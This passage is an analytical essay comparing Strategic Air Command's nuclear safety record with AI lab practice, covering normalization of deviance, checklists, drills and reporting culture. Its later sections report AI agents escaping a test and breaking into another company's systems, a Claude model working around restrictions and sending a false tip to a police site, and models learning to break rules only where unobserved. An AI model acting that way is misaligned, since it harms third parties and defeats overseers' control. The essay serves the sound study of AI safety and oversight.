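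The crash was about seven miles from the base, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), so a direct hit was plausible. A nuclear explosion was much less likely, since the conventional explosives detonated without producing a nuclear yield. Sagan's full scenario was therefore possible but remote. SAC's later planning is stronger evidence for his view. Civilians cancelled the airborne alert after the crash, but SAC kept planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

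### SAC and the four conditions

SAC's leaders worked hard to prevent flying accidents, but they put readiness first. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the Berkeley group observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. Safety did not seriously conflict with other goals there. LeMay gave up much of that freedom when he told SAC to behave as if it were already at war. SAC comes close to meeting the first condition for aircraft but does not meet it for nuclear weapons, least of all after 1957, when it began flying sealed bombs on routine alert.

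SAC had plenty of redundancy, such as LeMay's two-person checklists. Later, though, it treated the Minuteman's second control centre as an obstacle to get around, and the aircraft that provided the extra check at Thule carried four hydrogen bombs.

SAC trained its people as thoroughly as theorists of high reliability recommend, but gave them little discretion, because LeMay wanted standard procedure to replace personal judgement. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor can use this freedom only to make operations safer, and cannot order an aircraft to land. SAC's officers at Malmstrom, by contrast, used their ingenuity to make a launch easier. Andrus later said he had been in SAC long enough to believe that professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system.

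SAC's record on learning is mixed. LeMay made commanders explain their crashes to him, and the accident rate fell. If Sagan is right about 1962 and 1973, SAC learned far less from near misses with nuclear weapons, which left no wreckage that had to be explained.

### Could discipline hide errors?

Sagan argues that strong discipline, which high reliability theorists count as a safeguard, can also hide errors. A close-knit unit may care so much about its reputation that it dismisses outsiders and dissenters, or even covers up mistakes. Leaders also have good reason to blame an accident on an operator, because this clears them and firing one person usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet when they can, so the people able to fix the procedure may never hear about the problem.

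LeMay's penalties could have discouraged people from reporting mistakes. Suppose a mechanic who reports his own mistake is certain to be punished, while one who hides it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Hiding the mistake is then better for him unless the punishment for concealment is more than ten times as bad. Harsher penalties for mistakes increase the incentive to hide them, while forgiving reported mistakes reduces it. The Berkeley group found something close to forgiveness in the organisations it studied. According to *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022), people there were unusually willing to report errors, and their organisations rewarded them for it.

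But LeMay used radar scoring and surprise inspections, so he did not depend on people to report their own mistakes, and nobody could hide a crashed B-36. Sagan's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the fall in SAC's accident rate. LeMay also held wing commanders responsible, so blame did not fall only on the lowest ranks. This may not have made reporting any more honest, since a colonel who fears for his job has a motive to hide problems and more power to do so than his subordinates.

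The argument applies best to mistakes that only the people involved saw, such as a wrongly fitted part that a mechanic noticed and quietly replaced. These mistakes could have warned SAC of a weapons accident, but LeMay's punishments gave people a reason not to report them. There is no direct evidence of how much went unreported. The cover-up Sagan describes took place after the 1962 crisis, under Power, and a successful cover-up in 1952 would have left little for a historian to find.

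### The dispute between the two schools

Sagan's book set two lines of research publicly against each other. Perrow welcomed the book. In a review quoted by Princeton University Press, he credited Sagan with bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

Bourrier reports that in 1994 La Porte denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and described it as a follow-up. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, an essay first published in 1987, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) had already accepted that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, and they were trying to explain the exceptions.

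Rochlin had doubts about the theory's name because "high reliability" suggested an absolute standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, since the group was describing how people manage a demanding technology, not certifying that they would never fail. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte also cautioned that the features the group had found might be necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

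These qualifications make the theory more believable but also harder to test. If SAC failed to meet one of the conditions, its near misses don't count against the theory. Even if it had met all four, a defender could reply that the conditions were never meant to be sufficient.

Perrow did not accept that high reliability theory grew out of his own theory. He also accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or becoming too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. The charge has some force, because the group chose organisations that it already considered reliable. But Perrow and Sagan worked from documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong, and such documents contain little about the days when everything went well. Perrow also admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents,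 which would make his theory hard to test fairly.

### Reliability and safety are different

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. They define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every part worked correctly. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they extended during descent, as engineers knew they would. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

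Always/never draws the same distinction between reliability ("always") and safety ("never"). LeMay's methods made SAC more reliable, in that its crews were more likely to reach and hit their targets, but they did not automatically make its weapons safer. Weeks before LeMay left, a hydrogen bomb fell from a B-36 at Kirtland during a standard procedure. At Malmstrom, SAC's airmen made the missiles more reliable by making them less safe. Dulac and colleagues describe the general problem that employees can serve the mission very reliably while compromising safety.

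SAC might still qualify as a high reliability organisation by one of the school's definitions. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer is tens of thousands, the organisation qualifies. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still operating would pass, because one can imagine a catastrophic failure in every second of hazardous work. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

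Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow. He classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. He also saw redundancy as the main way to make such systems safer, although engineers can often remove the hazard or loosen the coupling instead, for example by keeping the core out of the bomb, as in SAC's early weapons. On this reasoning, the switch to sealed weapons made SAC more vulnerable to a nuclear accident after LeMay left, even if its crews remained as disciplined as before.

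Leveson and colleagues think Sagan's near misses do not settle the dispute, because readers can take them as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well.

### How much can zero explosions prove?

The Department of Defense's list of 32 accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, seems to favour the second reader. As with the 23 weapons exposed to fire, suppose that each accident had the same independent chance, *p*, of causing one. The chance that none did is then (1 − *p*)^32, which equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 8.9 percent.

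The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about one in eleven per accident. If the risk had been higher, the probability of a clean record would have been below one in twenty. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out one that high.

The count of 32 is uncertain. It includes accidents from all the American armed services, such as the loss of a Navy jet that rolled off an aircraft carrier in 1965, so SAC's own total is smaller. It also omits four accidents at Johnston Island, and adding them would lower the bound to 8 percent.

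Accidents in which the bomb had no core weaken the inference much more, because they provide no evidence about how complete weapons behave. None of the eight accidents under LeMay involved a complete weapon, and excluding them raises the bound to about 12 percent. Some of the 24 later accidents also involved incomplete weapons. The rows for 15 and 10 in the table are illustrations, not actual counts.

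| Accidents that could have caused a nuclear explosion | 95 percent upper bound on the chance per accident |
|---|---|
| 36 (official list plus Johnston Island) | 8.0 percent |
| 32 (official list) | 8.9 percent |
| 24 (official list without LeMay's eight) | 11.7 percent |
| 15 | 18.1 percent |
| 10 | 25.9 percent |
| 0 (LeMay's command alone) | No limit below 100 percent |

The accidents were not equally dangerous either. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in most past incidents only one or two things went wrong, so many posed no serious risk, but at Goldsboro a single switch prevented the explosion. Engineers can justify a much lower estimate of the risk by testing components and analysing designs, but there were too few accidents for the record alone to support one. To show from a clean record, with the same 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below one in a million per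 accident, the United States would have needed about three million accidents.

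## What do writers on AI take from SAC, and does the comparison hold?

Few writers on AI mention SAC, and texts that recommend it as a model for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are rare. Most who look to the past for lessons draw on nuclear history or aviation in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain. They cover the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. None of these subjects is how an armed service handled its weapons from day to day, which is what could be learned from SAC.

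The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February roundtable on these risks. Writers on AI often take the nuclear power station as their model rather than the bomber base. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that auditors examine the safety culture of AI developers, and uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of safety culture, which requires safety to be an "overriding priority". SAC would not meet that definition, however strict its discipline, because its overriding priority was readiness.

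David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was also thinking of power stations when resigning in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer worked. Robinson wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers.

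In November OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

### Recklessness and seriousness

AI safety researchers have read Schlosser's *Command and Control*, and one posted notes on it that draw directly on SAC's record. The notes describe a Cold War full of gambles and near misses, in which hierarchies hid how badly the weapons were protected. But they also give examples of people taking the danger seriously. The United States spent billions on security, including a two-person rule and codes in hundreds of missile silos, even though such measures made the arsenal less efficient. Officials took their worries about airborne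 alert to the president and got the flights cancelled. A few engineers pushed through better weapon designs. The researcher thought these efforts were more consequential than current investment in securing AI.

The notes also compare always/never with a trade-off in AI control, the practice of placing checks on a model in case it misbehaves. Checks that block every suspicious action will also block some useful work.

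The encouraging half of this reading needs qualifying, because SAC ended airborne alert only after two crashes had scattered plutonium, and the services were slow to refit the older bombs. A smaller observation in the notes may be more useful to a lab. Some safety measures succeeded because an engineer had warned a superior in writing, and the superior would have been blamed if something then went wrong. Fear of blame usually encourages people to hide problems, but a written warning can make it a reason to act.

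### The eight zeros

Writers on catastrophic AI risk also cite SAC's missile codes as evidence that people can make a good lock useless. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later did research at Princeton. It covers 1962 to 1977, after LeMay had left SAC, although he was the Air Force's chief of staff when that period began.

Each Minuteman launch centre had a panel with eight dials, and the crew's launch keys did not work unless the dials were set to the right code. According to Blair (2015), the code was 00000000. The dials were already set to zero, and the launch checklist required the crew to confirm this.

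In 2014 the Air Force denied this, telling Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair responded with documents, including a 1973 technical manual that gave 00000000 as the normal setting and whose launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. By March 1978 the checklist included such a step.

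According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. To make up for the heavier duty, it planned to let one of the two crew members sleep on shift. It therefore removed the code from the launch centres, so that a crew would receive it only as part of a genuine launch order.

The documents support Blair on the most important point, that until 1977 the lock offered no protection against the crews themselves. The Air Force could perhaps argue that dials left at zero did not amount to a code, but SAC's history refers to the launch centre's "independent launch capability" and to the need to eliminate it.

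The version that circulates in writing on AI omits the denial and the reason for the repair. SAC made the lock work only when it wanted to cut staff. The notes on Schlosser list codes in silos as a sign of seriousness, so writers have used the same equipment to support opposite conclusions. The spending on the locks was real, but for about fifteen years the procedure for using them cancelled much of their benefit.

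### Do AI labs drift?

Blair adds that missile crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. This is a good example of the normalization of deviance, in which breaking safety rules comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had seen seals erode on earlier flights that landed safely.

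Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI labs in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Their cases are Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They cite Sagan for the general point that political pressure and bureaucratic interest in the wider institution shape how its units behave and make failures more likely. They cite him again on the pressure created by competition among labs and between the United States and China. They do not discuss the bombers and missiles on which Sagan based his conclusions.

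They name four causes of drift and argue that all of them operate at AI labs:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, until those who urge caution have to prove that a launch is dangerous.
- Each success makes the next risk look smaller. A lab may treat good test results and an uneventful release as evidence that its next, more capable model will be safe.
- Safety staff, product staff and leaders work apart, so a warning may never reach anyone with the power to act on it.
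- Independent oversight weakens. AI labs write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

Barkett and colleagues point to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it is weaker evidence of drift because it does not establish that OpenAI had come to accept such failures as normal.

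The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence. Resignations by safety staff and repeated changes to safety policies fit its theory, but would also fit a company that was learning. The paper suggests checking whether a lab's policy changes follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or its rivals' moves, which would indicate drift.

All three of the paper's cases ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly, as the paper acknowledges. SAC would be a useful addition because it faced similar pressures for decades, and some of its crews ignored safety rules, yet it never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

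### Checklists and drills

One objection to borrowing SAC's methods is that checklists suit work people already understand. A B-50 crew repeated known tasks on a known machine, while an AI lab is building something new. One critic in online discussions of high reliability organisations has proposed chip and self-driving car companies as a better model. These companies often have a testing team larger than the design team, and they reward it for finding serious faults. A self-driving car may at first operate only in certain areas and weather, and the company extends those limits as evidence builds up.

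*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that it often takes a disaster to produce one. LeMay could draw on decades of crashes, but AI labs have much less experience, and most people would prefer that they not gain it through disasters.

But parts of a lab's work are routine, such as granting access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), setting up the closed environment for a test, and being on call for alarms. SAC's challenge-and-response method would suit these jobs well. Before a test, for example, one engineer could read out each connection to the internet while another confirmed that it was closed.

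A checklist like this covers only the routes its writer thought of. OpenAI's agents got out in July by chaining several exploits, which a checklist might well have missed. The eight zeros show a different weakness, since SAC's crews could follow their checklist perfectly and, in doing so, confirm that the lock was open.

Surprise drills should transfer more easily. A lab could tell its staff without warning that a model had escaped, then time how long they took to shut it down. The drill is worthwhile only if the shutdown works. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual warning that, after one type of alarm, a single further fault could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, according to Blair, SAC could do little except park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it fell in and crushed the missile. OpenAI's 35 seconds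 is a great improvement, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order.

Testing the model itself is harder than drilling the staff. SAC could measure how far a bomb would have landed from its target, but nobody has a comparable measure of an AI model's safety. Barkett and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot verify that a model will behave as safely in use as it does in a test. Good scores may therefore mean as little as those of SAC's crews in 1948, who practised on reflectors in the ocean rather than realistic targets.

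### Punishment and reporting

LeMay punished people for breaking procedure even when no harm resulted. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, like the one in American aviation, which is close to the opposite of LeMay's approach. A lab can combine the two if it punishes concealment and deliberate violations but not honest reports.

A lab that encourages reporting should expect to look less safe, because more of its incidents will be recorded. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 minor incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, long after SAC had closed, and cites it as evidence of continuing danger. The list also shows that people were filing reports. A service that punished people for filing them would probably have had a shorter list and known less about its weapons.

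In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These were near misses, or close to it, and Anthropic reported them and changed its procedures, whereas SAC, by Sagan's account, often did neither after 1962.

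One incident, however, took two months to detect and report. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). A lab has an advantage over SAC because it can record what its models do instead of waiting for somebody to confess, but a person or another program still has to read the records.

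Punishment could also go wrong with the models themselves. If a lab trains a model against every violation it detects, the model may learn to follow the rules, or it may learn to break them only where the lab does not look. SAC's mechanics faced a similar incentive when they could hide a mistake.

### Outside engineers

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff at AI labs to have the kind of veto that Bob Peurifoy had over new weapons at Sandia. Under their proposal, these staff could delay or halt a release, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule them. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations also make room for "curmudgeons", or relentlessly critical thinkers, a description that fits Peurifoy well.

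A veto over new releases is not enough, as Peurifoy found with the older bombs. An AI lab can change a model on its own servers far more easily than the military could refit bombs at bases around the world. But if the lab has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

Outsiders also need to know enough to object. Sandia's engineers had helped design the bombs, so the Air Force could not easily dismiss them as ignorant. Barkett and colleagues observe that in AI, the relevant expertise builds up inside the labs. Rival labs have it too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models before release, according to Fortune (2026). But the same article describes open hostility between the two companies' leaders, so such testing is a fragile basis for oversight.

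### Pressure to be ready, pressure to be first

The pressure on SAC to be ready and the pressure on AI labs to be first can each override an official policy that nobody has repealed. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War. Official policy was that the United States would absorb a first wave of attacks before it responded. Butler recalled that "at the operational level it was never accepted", and that planners built a system which pushed the president to launch before the first warheads arrived. A release schedule that left no time to follow a lab's safety policy could override it in the same way.

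Labs do have more freedom to stop than SAC had, and in this respect they are more like an aircraft carrier in peacetime. SAC could not have grounded its bombers during a crisis without weakening the threat of retaliation. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused some training after hacks by rogue agents. A month later, Constantin reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model because it failed the company's own safety tests.

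A lab that pauses still loses ground to its rivals, and better safeguards do not always remove the danger. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase overall risk, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. In the same model, competition appears particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

### Where the comparison breaks down

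Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful despite the differences between AI and nuclear technology, because finding that a nuclear method will not work for AI is itself a lesson. In the comparison with SAC, the largest difference is that a bomb does not act by itself. The bomb at Goldsboro went through arming steps that its designers had chosen, and engineers could trace them afterwards. Developers do not choose an AI model's behaviour in such detail. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing it".

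The strong links in a modern bomb work because an accidental fault, such as a broken wire, is unlikely to produce the right code. An AI agent that meets a barrier may look for a way around it, as Claude did. In that respect it is more like the airmen who rewired the control centre at Malmstrom than a bomb. SAC's methods for supervising people may therefore be more relevant to AI agents than its methods for storing weapons. An agent could be scored constantly and inspected without warning, although SAC's threats to people's careers would have no equivalent.

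AI models also change faster than SAC's aircraft did. LeMay's methods took about two years to show their full effect, and the aircraft stayed in service for years. A lab may replace its best model several times in two years. Barkett and colleagues conclude that each generation needs its own evidence of safety, just as a good record with the B-36 would not have shown that the B-47 was safe.

Finally, AI labs are private competitors. In 1948 one chief of staff could replace SAC's commander and change how the whole bomber force trained. Nobody has that authority over all the labs, and a company that adopts strict discipline cannot impose it on the others. But AI lab employees can speak more freely than SAC's could. Robinson published his objections in a national magazine as he left. Sandia's engineers raised theirs in official briefings, and the government kept much of what they wrote secret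 for decades.
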